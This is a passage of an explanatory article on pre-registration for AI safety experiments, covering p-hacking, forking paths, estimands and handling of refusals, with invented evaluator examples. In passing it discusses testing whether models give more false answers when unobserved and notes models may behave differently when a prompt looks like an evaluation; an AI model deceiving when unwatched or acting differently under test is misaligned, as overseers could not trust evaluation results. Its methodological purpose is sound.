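# Pre-registration in AI safety experiments: separating confirmatory tests from exploratory analysis

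## Why safety experiments separate confirmatory tests from exploration

Pre-registration means writing a dated record of what a study will test, how the researchers will measure the answer and how they will analyse the data, before those data exist. Medical researchers adopted it first, for clinical trials, and psychologists and economists took it up in the 2010s. In AI safety it applies mainly to experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. These experiments check whether a model will give false answers, help with a dangerous request or behave differently when it is being tested.

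Pre-registration separates confirmatory analysis from exploratory analysis. An analysis is confirmatory if the researcher fixed the hypothesis, the data and the method before the result could influence any of them. It is exploratory if the researcher chose or changed any of them in response to the data. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) describe the first as testing hypotheses with new observations and the second as generating hypotheses from existing ones. Science needs exploration to produce hypotheses, but it causes problems when researchers publish a pattern they found this way as though they had tested it.

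Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model gives more false answers when its instructions say that nobody will read the conversation. She runs 200 conversations with a prompt that announces a human reviewer and 200 with a prompt that rules one out, and finds no meaningful difference. She thinks the wording may have been too subtle, so she tries three others. When the model refuses to answer, she can drop the conversation, count it as honest, or repeat the question until she gets an answer. Four wordings and three ways of handling refusals make twelve analyses, one of which gives p = 0.03. Her paper reports only that analysis and concludes that the model deceives more when it is unobserved.

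A reader would be wrong to take the p = 0.03 in her paper at face value, even though every number in the paper is correct and each choice is defensible.

### The arithmetic of false positives

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if in truth there were none. By convention, researchers in many fields call a result statistically significant when p falls below 0.05. The convention buys a false-positive rate of 5%: where no effect exists, a researcher who runs one test will wrongly announce an effect one time in twenty. But the guarantee covers one test, chosen in advance. For k independent tests the chance of at least one false positive is

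1 − 0.95^k

With 20 tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.358 = 0.642, or 64%. Fourteen tests are enough to make a false positive more likely than not. The evaluator's twelve tests would give 46% if they were independent, but different refusal rules reuse many of the same conversations, so the tests tend to succeed and fail together. Her true figure is therefore lower than 46%, though still well above the 5% that her readers will assume.

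Choices that a researcher could defensibly have made differently are called researcher degrees of freedom. Trying several of them and reporting the one that gives the wanted result is p-hacking. If a researcher notices that an effect appears only in conversations about money, and then writes an introduction predicting exactly that, she is hypothesising after the results are known (HARKing). HARKing hides the search most thoroughly, because the reader sees a prediction that came true.

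In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations to measure how often common flexibility in data analysis produces false positives. They generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, starting from a design with two conditions and 20 observations in each, and counted how often at least one of a set of analyses gave a p-value below 0.05.

| Liberty taken | False-positive rate |
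|---|---|
| Testing two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or neither | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and reporting any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| Flexible outcomes and added observations | 14.4% |
| Flexible outcomes, added observations and flexible controls | 30.9% |
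| All four liberties | 60.7% |

Even with a stricter threshold of 0.01, a researcher who took all four would still get a significant result in 21.5% of the noise samples. The risk of checking results as they come in is easy to underrate because checking feels like diligence. In a further simulation, a researcher started with 10 observations per condition, tested again after every additional one, and stopped once the result was significant or the count reached 50. That researcher found a nonexistent effect 22% of the time. An evaluator who watches the results while her runs finish, and halts them when the gap looks convincing, is doing much the same thing.

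Simmons and colleagues then took the same liberties in an experiment with real students. In one version of their report, 20 undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or a control tune, and those who heard The Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth (p = 0.040), which a song cannot cause. They printed a fuller version alongside it, with 34 students and a third song whose condition they had dropped. They had also checked the results after every ten or so participants and picked the age of the participant's father as a control variable from a long list of questions. Without that control, p was 0.33.

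Researchers can do all this without being dishonest. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, the same team found that researchers had discarded reaction times as "too fast" at cut-offs of 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds, among other rules. None of these cut-offs is wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them afterwards, to herself as well as to others. The team argues that a person who faces an ambiguous choice and hopes for a particular result will tend to conclude sincerely that the right choice is the one that produces it.

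Language-model experiments often have hundreds or thousands of observations per condition, far more than the 20 here. Larger samples would hardly change the false-positive rates for choosing among outcomes, controls and conditions, because a test at the 5% level has the same false-positive rate at any sample size. They would make the spurious effects smaller, though, so a reader who looks at the size of a difference as well as its p-value has some protection, at least against this kind of noise.

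### Forking paths, with nobody fishing

The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can have a multiple-comparisons problem even if she had her hypothesis from the start and ran only one test.

Suppose the evaluator is more careful. She settles on one wording, runs 200 conversations in each condition, and plans a single comparison of how often the model gives false answers. She has no rule for refusals because it didn't occur to her that they would matter. The upper row of the table shows the data she gets, and the lower row shows data she could just as easily have got. The p-values come from an ordinary two-sided test of the difference between two proportions.

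| | Reviewer announced | No reviewer | p, refusals kept in | p, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she got | 20 false, 60 refusals | 34 false, 20 refusals | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| What she might have got | 20 false, 20 refusals | 30 false, 60 refusals | 0.13 | 0.01 |

After looking at her results, she decides to count refusals as conversations with no false answer, because a refusal deceives nobody. The comparison is then 10% false answers against 17%, with p = 0.04. She has run one test and has a sound reason for it.

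Suppose she had the other data instead, with the refusals concentrated in the condition without a reviewer. She would notice that they obscure the comparison. She would reason that a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have told the truth, so those conversations should be excluded from the analysis. The remaining conversations give 11% against 21%, with p = 0.01. She has again run one test and has a sound reason for the exclusion.

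In each case she applied only one rule, but which one depended on the data. If she repeated the experiment many times on a model that behaves identically in both conditions, and always settled on the rule that favoured her hypothesis, she would have two chances of a significant result each time, and her false-positive rate would be between 5% and 10%. Other choices that depend on the data raise the rate further, such as what counts as a false answer, whether to drop conversations that the model cut short, and whether to pool two versions of the model. She wouldn't notice that she was choosing, because she sees only one data set, and the right rule for it looks obvious.

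Gelman and Loken write y for the data, T for the test and φ for all the choices that go into the test. A researcher who fixed φ beforehand computes T(y; φ). A researcher who fishes computes T(y; φ_j) for many different j and reports the best result. The evaluator computes T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. Gelman and Loken think a great many researchers do the same as the evaluator. When told they have a multiple-comparisons problem, these researchers think they are being accused of fishing and truthfully deny it. They then wrongly conclude that their analysis was as good as one fixed in advance.

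Gelman and Loken grant that it sounds paradoxical to fault a study for analyses that nobody ran, and they trace the paradox to the p-value itself. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give such a result across data sets that did not occur, so anyone who quotes one has to be able to say what the procedure would have been for those data sets. A researcher may reply that she found what she found, and that a different result would rightly have led to a different paper. They are sympathetic to that reply, but a researcher who makes it can no longer rely on the p-value.

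Gelman and Loken's most telling example is a pair of papers that appeared in the same psychology journal in the same year. One reported that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink, and compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. The other reported an effect of fertility on voting intentions, and compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, leaving out the rest. Both found statistically significant effects. The team behind the clothing study protested that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but answer that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. For example, an effect for red alone or pink alone would have fit the theory as well. Comparing the two papers shows that reasonable teams use different rules for choosing which days to compare, and that these rules were less forced than they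 felt. It doesn't prove that either team would have switched rules if its data had come out differently.

Refusal handling is an easy fork to miss because researchers choose it while cleaning the data, before they run any statistics. A later post on Gelman's blog makes this point in its title, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018).

Where new data are easy to get, Gelman and Loken recommend following an exploratory experiment with a second one that uses a pre-registered protocol. They cite a team of psychologists who tested their own finding this way. The team had found a large and significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task, and estimated that a replication would have more than a 99% chance of detecting it. When they repeated the experiment with a large new sample, they got p = 0.59. Gelman and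 Loken thought pre-registration was hardly possible for most of their own work, on elections and the economy, because the data are old and familiar and researchers can't collect data on new financial crises on demand. Evaluators of language models can often collect a new data set the same day.

### Where pre-registration came from

Pre-registration began in medicine, where the first worry was unpublished trial results. Calls for registries go back at least to 1974 (Turner, 2004, *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*). In 1986 John Simes pooled the evidence on chemotherapy for ovarian cancer twice, once from published trials and once from registered ones, and got different answers (Fernández-González, 2023, *Registering transparency*). The United States authorised a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 1997 and opened it in 2000, but many companies' trials remained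 hidden from the public. That changed because of a lawsuit in June 2004, in which the attorney general of New York accused the drug company GlaxoSmithKline of withholding negative results on the antidepressant Paxil in children. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in its journals for every trial that began recruiting from 1 July 2005 (*Surgical trials and trial registers*). The World Health Organization launched a registry platform in 2006.

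Psychologists took up pre-registration after an embarrassing episode. In 2011 Daryl Bem, using methods common in the field, published nine experiments that appeared to show people sensing future events. Other teams failed to reproduce his findings, as the review *International initiatives to enhance awareness and uptake of open research in psychology* relates, and attention turned to how he could have obtained them. In 2015 a collaboration of 270 scientists reported repeating 100 published experiments. *Replication* (Fabry and Fischer, 2015) reports that 97% of the originals had significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and that the effects in the repeats were about half as large. Reforms had already begun by then. The first pre-registered studies appeared on a public registry, the Open Science Framework, in 2012, and in 2013 *Cortex* became the first psychology journal to accept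 Registered Reports, papers whose plans reviewers judge before there are results. A parapsychology journal had run a forerunner of that scheme from 1976 to 1992 (Wiseman and Watt, 2026, *Study preregistration*). Economists also opened a registry in 2013. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 519 researchers and found that 86% had pre-registered at least one study.

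### Many choices at almost no cost

Experiments on language models involve all the choices about design and analysis that a psychology experiment does, and many more. Cost used to limit how many options a researcher could try, but it no longer does in these experiments.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 degrees of freedom, in seven groups, for behavioural experiments in which a researcher treats a model as the participant and records what it does. The paper covers such experiments in general, and many safety experiments have this form.

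| Stage | Choices on Vaccaro's list |
|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Family; version; settings such as temperature (how random the output is) and random seed; allowance of tokens, turns and time; fine-tuned or base model |
| Scaffold and environment | Memory; tools and sandbox; which instructions go in the system message; number and roles of agents; timing and batching of requests |
| Prompt | Wording; worked examples; length of context; retrieved documents; order of instructions |
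| Design | Tasks; scenarios; number of samples per condition |
| Processing the responses | Parsing and coding; refusals; criteria for a valid response; retries |
| Analysis | Definition of the outcome; method of aggregation; statistical test; covariates; number of metrics tried; exclusions |
| Reporting | Which models, prompts and conditions appear; HARKing; undisclosed pilot studies |

Twelve wordings, six model versions, four temperatures, three refusal rules and three definitions of the outcome can be combined into 2,592 specifications (complete sets of these choices), and a researcher could defend nearly any of them. If the refusal rules only keep, drop or relabel responses, neither they nor the outcome definitions require new runs, so 288 sets of conversations are enough to test every specification. At 100 conversations per set and one cent per conversation, the entire search costs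 $288. Long tasks in which a model uses tools cost more per run, but the choices made after data collection still add no cost.

Vaccaro compares this with two older kinds of research. Psychologists also have many choices in how they run a study, but each new configuration means recruiting and paying participants and satisfying an ethics board, which limits how many they try. Machine-learning researchers who score systems on standard benchmarks can rerun them easily, but a fixed test set and a fixed metric leave less room to adjust the experiment. An experimenter who writes her own prompts to study a model's behaviour can rerun her experiment as easily as the benchmark researcher and change it as freely as the psychologist. She also has no held-out test set to check her results against, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. Readers can't see how much she searched, since a paper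 on one company's model need not mention that its author also tried two competitors' models, or that the prompt in the appendix was the fifteenth draft. Vaccaro offers a registration template to address this, and she rejects the objection that registration is pointless when experiments are so easy to run.

Cheap runs have the statistical benefit of allowing large samples. Gelman and Loken allow that multiplicity would matter much less with large samples, large real differences, precise measurement and low variation. But more samples only reduce the noise within a specification, such as one wording of a prompt, and don't address the differences between specifications. Running one prompt ten thousand times establishes very precisely what the model does with that prompt. If the behaviour changes with the wording, the researcher's choice of wording determines the result, and the ten thousand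 runs only give that result a tiny p-value.

Those differences can be very large. Vaccaro illustrated this with a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of people to let an arbitrary number pull their estimates towards it. For example, people who are first asked whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 kilometres tend to give higher estimates of its length. Anchoring is among the best-replicated findings about human judgment. Vaccaro gave five estimation questions to nine language models from three families. She tested every combination of three system-prompt conditions (a human-like persona, an incentive or no system prompt), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of delivering the anchor and two rules for outliers, which made 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an index that is zero when the anchor has no effect and positive when estimates move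 towards it. Human studies typically give values between 0.3 and 0.6.

The results ranged from strongly negative, with estimates moving away from the anchor, to above 1.0, a stronger effect than people usually show. A researcher with this grid could truthfully report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. She could even pick three models from different families that agree and present their agreement as a robustness check.

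Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. Part of the spread must reflect real variation, since a model may anchor on one question and not on another, and a competent study would average over the questions, whereas her grid treats each as a separate specification. The simulation therefore does not yield a false-positive rate, and it contains no evidence about how often researchers search through specifications this way. It does show that a researcher who did so could have reached any possible conclusion.

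### False alarms and false reassurance

People may use the result of a safety experiment to decide whether to release a model, hold it back or release it with restrictions. A false alarm can delay a harmless system or lead engineers to try to fix a behaviour that does not exist, and it makes the next warning easier to ignore. False reassurance can lead people to release a dangerous system.

The literature on p-hacking is mostly about false positives, because psychologists generally wanted to find effects. A company selling a model may well want to find none, and a convenient null result is easier to produce than a convenient discovery. Suppose the model does behave worse when unobserved, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting this, a common target. The chance of missing the effect at least once is 20% with one test and 67% (1 − 0.8^5) with five independent tests. If there were no effect,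 five tests at the 5% threshold would have only a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. A small sample or a weak prompt will usually produce a null result at the first attempt, and the 5% threshold does not protect against that.

Medicine has a documented case of the commercial motive. In 1998 a memo inside GlaxoSmithKline advised against stating that the company's trial of Paxil in adolescents had failed to demonstrate efficacy, because that would be "commercially unacceptable", as Fernández-González reports. The article published in 2001 called the drug effective and well tolerated in adolescents. An AI developer with a launch date has an obvious reason to prefer a clean evaluation, and so perhaps does an outside evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. Researchers can also have reasons to prefer an alarming result. Someone who has argued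 for years that models deceive their users has a stake in finding deception, and a frightening result attracts more readers than a dull one. It is hard to say how strong these motives are in practice, but according to Simmons and colleagues, researchers need not be conscious of them to be influenced.

The evaluator with four wordings and three refusal rules had twelve possible analyses, and she reported the only one that showed deception. If she had worked for the developer, she could have reported any of the other eleven, which showed none.

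## Stating the hypothesis and the primary estimand

A pre-registered hypothesis must be one that the data could contradict. The question "does the scaffold make the model less safe?", which *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied with six models, is too vague for that. A scaffold is the code and prompts around a model that let it take several steps, use tools or divide a task. An evaluator who registers only this question could answer yes if the model gives more dangerous answers, refuses fewer requests, or does worse on one topic out of ten. In the last case, she could also answer no by pointing to the other nine topics.

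She can make the question testable by fixing the model, the scaffold, the requests and the meaning of "unsafe". Her hypothesis could be that, on these 1,500 scenarios, this version of the model gives unsafe answers more often when it works through the scaffold than when it answers directly. If the rate is the same or lower with the scaffold, the hypothesis is wrong, though a large fall would still be an interesting discovery. She also has to state the largest difference she would treat as negligible (the equivalence margin) and choose a sample large enough to detect a bigger one.

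In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the international network NAAIMES, pre-registration includes drafting and approving the results report before work on the model begins. This is a good way to check whether a hypothesis can fail. An evaluator who drafts conclusions for a rise in unsafe answers, a fall and no difference will notice if all three support the hypothesis.

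### The parts of an estimand

An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. The term became standard in drug trials through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical requirements for drug regulators. Its members were concerned that people would misunderstand the "treatment effect" that a trial reports. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually cited as E9(R1), tells researchers to define the estimand before choosing a design and an estimator, which is the method for calculating the estimate. ICH warns against letting the available data and the usual method determine the question. An evaluator whose software prints an accuracy score by default can easily make that mistake.

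The table lists the parts of an estimand for a drug trial and for an invented experiment with a scaffold.

| Part | Drug trial | Scaffold experiment (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with moderate depression | 1,500 scenarios, each containing a request that could draw out dangerous help |
| Conditions compared | The drug and a placebo | One fixed model version with the scaffold and without it |
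| Outcome | Symptom score after eight weeks | Whether the answer is unsafe |
| Summary measure | Difference between the mean scores | Mean difference in the rate of unsafe answers |
| Events that interfere with measurement | The patient stops taking the drug, takes another one or dies | Refusals, empty outputs, tool failures, truncated answers |

The model answers each scenario once without the scaffold and once with it. For scenario i, let pᵢ(direct) be the probability of an unsafe answer without the scaffold and pᵢ(scaffold) the probability with it. The estimand is the average difference over all 1,500 scenarios:

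Δ = (1/1,500) × Σ [pᵢ(scaffold) − pᵢ(direct)]

Nobody can observe these probabilities. The evaluator sees one answer per condition and scores it 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. Her estimate of Δ is the share of unsafe answers with the scaffold minus the share without it, so a positive estimate means the scaffold raised the share of unsafe answers.

Both conditions use the same scenarios, so neither can look worse just because it was given harder ones. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what nine language models can report about their own computation, takes the same precaution. It pairs identical items across the real intervention and several control conditions, including a sham. Its appendix also sets out the population, the exclusion rules and which outcome supports which claim.

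The choice of summary measure can matter as much as the choice of outcome. A mean describes typical behaviour, while NAAIMES suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. If a model gives an unsafe answer 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who can try fifty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer (1 − 0.98^50). An evaluator worried about that attacker should register the chance of at least one unsafe answer in fifty attempts. This estimand differs from Δ, and one answer per condition is too little data to estimate it well.

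### Refusals, broken tools and cut-off answers

ICH calls the events in the last row of the table intercurrent events. They happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. ICH distinguishes them from missing data. If a patient stops taking a drug because it makes her sick, that is evidence about the drug, unlike a lost record. Likewise, a refusal is something the model did, while an answer lost to a network fault is missing data that the evaluator can recover by asking again.

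ICH describes five strategies for dealing with intercurrent events. All of them carry over to language models.

| Strategy | Use in the scaffold experiment |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy: use the outcome regardless of the event | A search tool fails halfway, and the evaluator scores whatever answer the model gave |
| Composite: make the event part of the outcome | A refusal counts as an answer that was not unsafe |
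| Hypothetical: ask what would have happened without the event | The length limit cuts an answer off, and the evaluator wants to know what the full answer would have contained |
| While on treatment: use only what happened before the event | The scaffold crashes at step 12, and the evaluator counts unsafe actions in the first 11 steps |
| Principal stratum: study only the cases in which the event would not occur (or only those in which it would) | The evaluator compares only scenarios that the model would answer both with the scaffold and without it |

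She can choose a different strategy for each kind of event, depending on why it happens. If her own settings cut answers short, the hypothetical strategy makes sense. She can raise the limit and run the scenario again, whereas in medicine this strategy requires strong assumptions because nobody can rerun a patient's year without the extra medication. But if the product on sale has the same limit, users will get the cut-off answer, so she should score it as it stands. Empty outputs raise the same problem. In *IatroBench* (2026), also by Gringras, one model's result changed sign depending on whether the analysis counted empty outputs as the worst possible harm or excluded them.

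The while-on-treatment strategy can make an unreliable scaffold look safer than it is, because a scaffold that crashes often gives the model fewer steps in which to do anything unsafe. ICH asks for particular care when the interrupting event, here a crash, is more common in one condition than in the other.

Tool failures are similar to non-use in trials that give people access to an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says researchers should separately report the effect of offering access, which includes people who never use the system, and the effect among people who do use it, because the two are relevant to different questions. Likewise, a scaffold whose tools fail on a tenth of the scenarios has one effect across all scenarios and another where the tools worked. A company deciding whether to install the scaffold needs to know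 the first effect, while an engineer about to fix the tools may care more about the second.

### Three estimands from one set of answers

Refusals need the most thought because a scaffold can easily change how often a model refuses. Suppose the scaffold in the invented experiment splits each request into harmless-looking pieces, and the results are as follows.

| | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
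|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 600 | 150 |
| Unsafe answers | 90 | 120 |
| Safe answers | 810 | 1,230 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,500 |

If refusals count as safe, the rate of unsafe answers rises by 2.0 percentage points, from 6.0% (90 of 1,500) to 8.0% (120 of 1,500), which supports the hypothesis.

If the evaluator excludes refusals, the scaffold now appears to make the model safer. The rate falls by 1.1 points, from 10.0% (90 of 900) without the scaffold to 8.9% (120 of 1,350) with it.

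Her third option is to score refusals separately. Unsafe answers rise by 2 points and refusals fall by 30, so to combine them into a single number she has to decide how bad a refusal is. If an unsafe answer scores 1, a refusal 0.2 and a safe answer 0, average harm falls from 0.14 to 0.10. The scaffold counts as an improvement whenever a refusal is scored as more than one fifteenth as bad as an unsafe answer. Penalizing refusals this way may be reasonable for a medical helpline, where a refusal can leave someone without urgent advice, but it would make little sense for requests for help with a bomb, which the model should refuse.

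These are three different estimands, and more data would not make them equal. The evaluator has to choose one based on the decision her result will inform. Vaccaro's registration template requires researchers to make this choice in advance.

The −1.1 comes from a change in which scenarios the model answered, as a cross-tabulation shows. Suppose the model answered 900 scenarios both ways, with 90 unsafe answers each time, and refused another 150 both ways. It refused the remaining 450 when asked directly but answered them through the scaffold, and 30 of those answers were unsafe. The scaffold made the model safer on none of these three groups. The unsafe rate among answered scenarios fell only because the 450 new answers were unsafe less often (6.7%) than the other 900 (10.0%). ICH gives the general warning that patients who experience an event on the drug often differ from those who experience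 it on the control, and that comparing whoever is left in each group mixes up the effect of the treatment with the differences between the patients.

She could legitimately ask whether the scaffold changes the answers to scenarios that the model would answer with or without it. That is a principal-stratum estimand, and in this data the difference is zero. In most drug trials, each patient receives only one of the treatments, so researchers have to guess which patients belong to such a group. An evaluator can run every scenario under both conditions. But with only one answer per condition, a scenario that the model refuses half the time would be included in the group or excluded from it by chance, so she would need several answers per condition for each scenario.

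### One primary estimand

The same answers have now given +2.0, −1.1 and 0, depending on the estimand. An evaluator who had registered "the difference in safety" could report any of these as her planned result. She prevents this by naming one estimand as primary. The claim in her conclusion then depends on that estimand alone, and the others are secondary.

If she wants to know how much dangerous material reaches users, she should make +2.0 the primary result and count refusals as safe. Her secondary estimands could be the change in the refusal rate, the difference among scenarios answered both ways, and the difference for each topic.

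A single primary test also keeps her false-positive rate for the main claim at 5%. She could instead name three primary estimands and divide the threshold among them, but each test would then need more data to detect the same effect. ICH requires a trial protocol to name a primary estimand and expects that choice to determine most of the design. Researchers should also define in advance any secondary estimands that are likely to support a regulator's decision, but they do not have to document one for every exploratory question.

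A single primary result can leave out important effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average effect can be near zero while some subgroups experience large effects in either direction. The primary result of the scaffold experiment also does not show the collapse in refusals, which many readers would consider the more important finding. In a similar situation, when clinical trials use outcomes regardless of an intercurrent event, ICH suggests defining a further estimand for the event itself, such as the proportion of patients in each group who took extra medication. For the evaluator, this means registering the refusal rate as a secondary outcome, so that readers see it whether it rises or falls.

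### These scenarios, all such scenarios, or all models

Δ is an average over 1,500 particular scenarios. That may be all a company needs if it uses the same 1,500 as a release test for every new model. The only uncertainty then is that the model might answer differently on another run. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring AI systems that businesses use, treats its score as a census of a fixed set of tasks, with no sampling error. Its claim therefore doesn't cover variation between runs or business tasks outside that set.

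Most readers will want to know about scenarios of this kind in general, so the estimand for them is the average difference over the whole population of such scenarios, of which the 1,500 are a sample. The estimate can be the same number, but it is less certain because another sample would have contained different scenarios. Running each scenario more often would not reduce this added uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. It compares 22 language models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly in their accuracy on the benchmark questions but not in their accuracy on all similar questions.

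The broader claim also depends on how the evaluator got her scenarios. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers who generalise from a benchmark score are inferring performance on randomly sampled, unseen data. The paper adds that the test items must be independent of the model, which rules out items the developer trained it on. An evaluator who wrote her own scenarios did not sample them at random, so she has to describe the population she wants to generalise to and argue that her scenarios resemble it.

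The proportions of scenario types matter too. Suppose that 500 of the 1,500 scenarios concern cyberattacks and account for all 30 additional unsafe answers. The difference is then +6 points for cyberattacks and zero for everything else. If only 5% of the relevant requests from real users concern cyberattacks, the difference weighted to match real use is 0.3 points, compared with 2.0 across the test scenarios. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes two estimands that the same runs can support, the average over the observed mix of tasks and the average over a stated target mix, and warns against reading a ranking under one as a ranking under the other.

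The definition of the population also determines whether replacing some scenarios later changes the estimand (*Measuring GEO Visibility*, 2026). If the evaluator defined a wider population beforehand, a new sample changes her estimate and perhaps its bias, but normally not the estimand. If she defined the population as the list of scenarios itself, changing the list changes the estimand.

The evaluator has tested one model with one scaffold, so for a claim about models in general she has a sample of one, however many scenarios she runs. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* similarly argues that a claim about a model apart from its scaffold requires testing several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold. In the study of six models, Gringras found that one scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points on a set of items and raised another's by 18.8. The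 average for those two models is a gain of one point, which is far from either model's result.

### Registering one quantity and measuring another

ICH cautions that changing the estimand during a trial can reduce the trial's credibility. *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how this can happen to researchers who plan carefully. They examined whether a retrieval system, in which a language model looks up documents and answers questions from them, reveals more personal data about someone when the query describes that person with a cultural stereotype.

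The experiment used 800 fictitious English documents, 200 for each of four cultural groups. Each document contained one invented piece of personal data, such as a phone number, and the model had instructions not to disclose personal data. The main comparison used 100 pairs of queries per group. In each pair, one query described the person with a stereotype ("who comes from a religious immigrant family") and the other with a neutral marker ("who is from a Spanish-speaking family"). Three things changed between the plan and the results.

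| | Registered | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the system for a summary | Asks directly for the piece of data |
| Filter | Llama-Guard-3, a language model that serves as a guard | A set of text patterns that match personal data |
| Outcome | Personal data that gets past the filter | Personal data that the model writes before the filter |

The registered quantity is what an attacker would receive from the complete system, whereas the reported one is what the model writes before any filtering. These could easily differ, for instance if stereotypes made the model reveal more but the guard caught all of the excess. Li and colleagues changed the query because requests for a summary drew out personal data 96 to 100% of the time, which left almost no room for a difference between the two descriptions. But they measured that ceiling before any filter, and the registered outcome was to be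 measured after one. They never ran Llama-Guard-3, so there might have been room for a difference in what got past it.

The researchers were right to class none of their results as confirmatory. They kept the registered hypothesis, sample size and significance test, but those applied to a quantity that they did not measure. They chose its replacement after seeing how the model behaved.

A reader who took the results as confirmatory would have concluded that the stereotype reduced leaks in the Latin American group, the opposite of the prediction. The leak rate in that group was 70% with the stereotype and 80% with the neutral descriptions, and the p-value of 0.006 passed the threshold of 0.0125 (5% divided among four tests). In three other groups the difference was 4 points or less. When Li and colleagues reran the neutral queries with seven other descriptions, their leak rate was also 70%,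 and the difference disappeared. The original three neutral descriptions had probably happened to draw out more data than most.

They counted a refusal as no leak and kept it in the analysis, because the wording of a query may cause the refusal. In the Latin American group, the refusal rate was 19% with the neutral description and 29% with the stereotype. Assuming no response both refused and leaked, excluding refusals would have given a leak rate of about 99% for both descriptions. The ten-point difference in leak rate therefore comes almost entirely from refusals, and excluding them would have hidden it.

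### Whether the items measure the property

Some of the leak study's problems were in its plan. The registered outcome counted names among the personal data that could leak, but the queries asking for a name already contained it. When Li and colleagues checked 20 responses to such queries, 17 repeated the name from the query, so most of these apparent leaks required no retrieval. With names excluded, the Latin American difference was 8.75 points with p = 0.039, which did not pass their threshold.

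A precise estimand cannot prevent this kind of error, because it defines a quantity in terms of scores on certain items, and those scores may not reflect the property the items are named after. *Measuring GEO Visibility* distinguishes the construct, which is the property of interest, from the operationalisation, which turns that property into situations and criteria a researcher can observe. Researchers choose the estimand after both steps. Gringras similarly found in the scaffold study that the items first registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not test a safety property.

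NAAIMES treats this as a separate step, in which evaluators explain why each task bears on the property, compare their test with existing ones and state what it leaves out. The guide covers tests of what models can do, not how they tend to behave, so it would exclude the scaffold experiment, but the same step makes sense there. NAAIMES also notes that models may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests an evaluation. If the 1,500 scenarios are obviously artificial, the model may refuse many of them because they look like a test. A scaffold that splits each scenario into pieces would hide the signs of a test, and unsafe answers would increase. The +2.0 points would then be a sound estimate of the registered estimand, but the scaffold might have no such effect on requests from real users, which don't contain those signs. The evaluator is more likely to notice this problem if she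 reads many of the scenarios, and the model's answers to some similar ones, before she registers the plan.

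## Fixing models, prompts, scoring and exclusions

The evaluator with the scaffold has registered her primary estimand, but she could still measure it with several models, prompts and scorers and choose among the results. To rule this out, her plan has to be complete enough that someone else could run the experiment from the document alone.

### Vaccaro's template

Vaccaro's registration template covers most of what such a plan needs. Its fields fall into six groups.

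| Group | What the researcher enters |
|---|---|
| Model, settings and prompts | Exact model version. For a hosted model, the version of the provider's interface and the access date; for a downloadable one, the hash of the model file (a short code that changes if the file does) and any rounding of its weights to save memory. Temperature, other sampling settings and seeds. Limits on tokens, time and retries. Every prompt word for word, with system message and examples. The source and selection of any retrieved documents |
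| Development history | Prompts and models tried beforehand, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Confirmatory and exploratory analyses | Which analyses are which. For the confirmatory ones, the primary outcome, statistical test, decision rule and exclusion criteria. If a model does the scoring, its version and prompt, and what happens when evaluators disagree or refuse |
| Robustness | Every prompt, model and setting that the study will compare, how it will combine the results, and a commitment to report all of them |
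| Staged designs | Rules for how the results of one stage change the next |
| Transparency | Whether and where the raw outputs, data and code will be available, and a statement that data collection has not begun |

A researcher can fill in every field and still leave herself free to choose later. Here are two entries for the exclusion criteria of the scaffold experiment.

| Vague | Executable |
|---|---|
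| "We will exclude invalid responses." | "If a request returns no text because of a network or server error, the script sends it again after one minute, at most three times. If there is still no text, we drop the scenario from both conditions. We do not repeat a request for any other reason. Refusals and empty answers count as not unsafe. The judge scores answers that reach the 4,000-token limit as they stand." |

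The vague entry doesn't specify whether refusals, empty answers and cut-off answers are invalid, so it allows eight data sets (2 × 2 × 2). Two people who followed the other entry would get the same data set. The evaluator can test this before she registers by giving a colleague the entry and some saved answers.

### From the model to the analysis code

The next table follows the order of the pipeline. Each sign in its last column is a reason to ask questions, but can also have an innocent cause.

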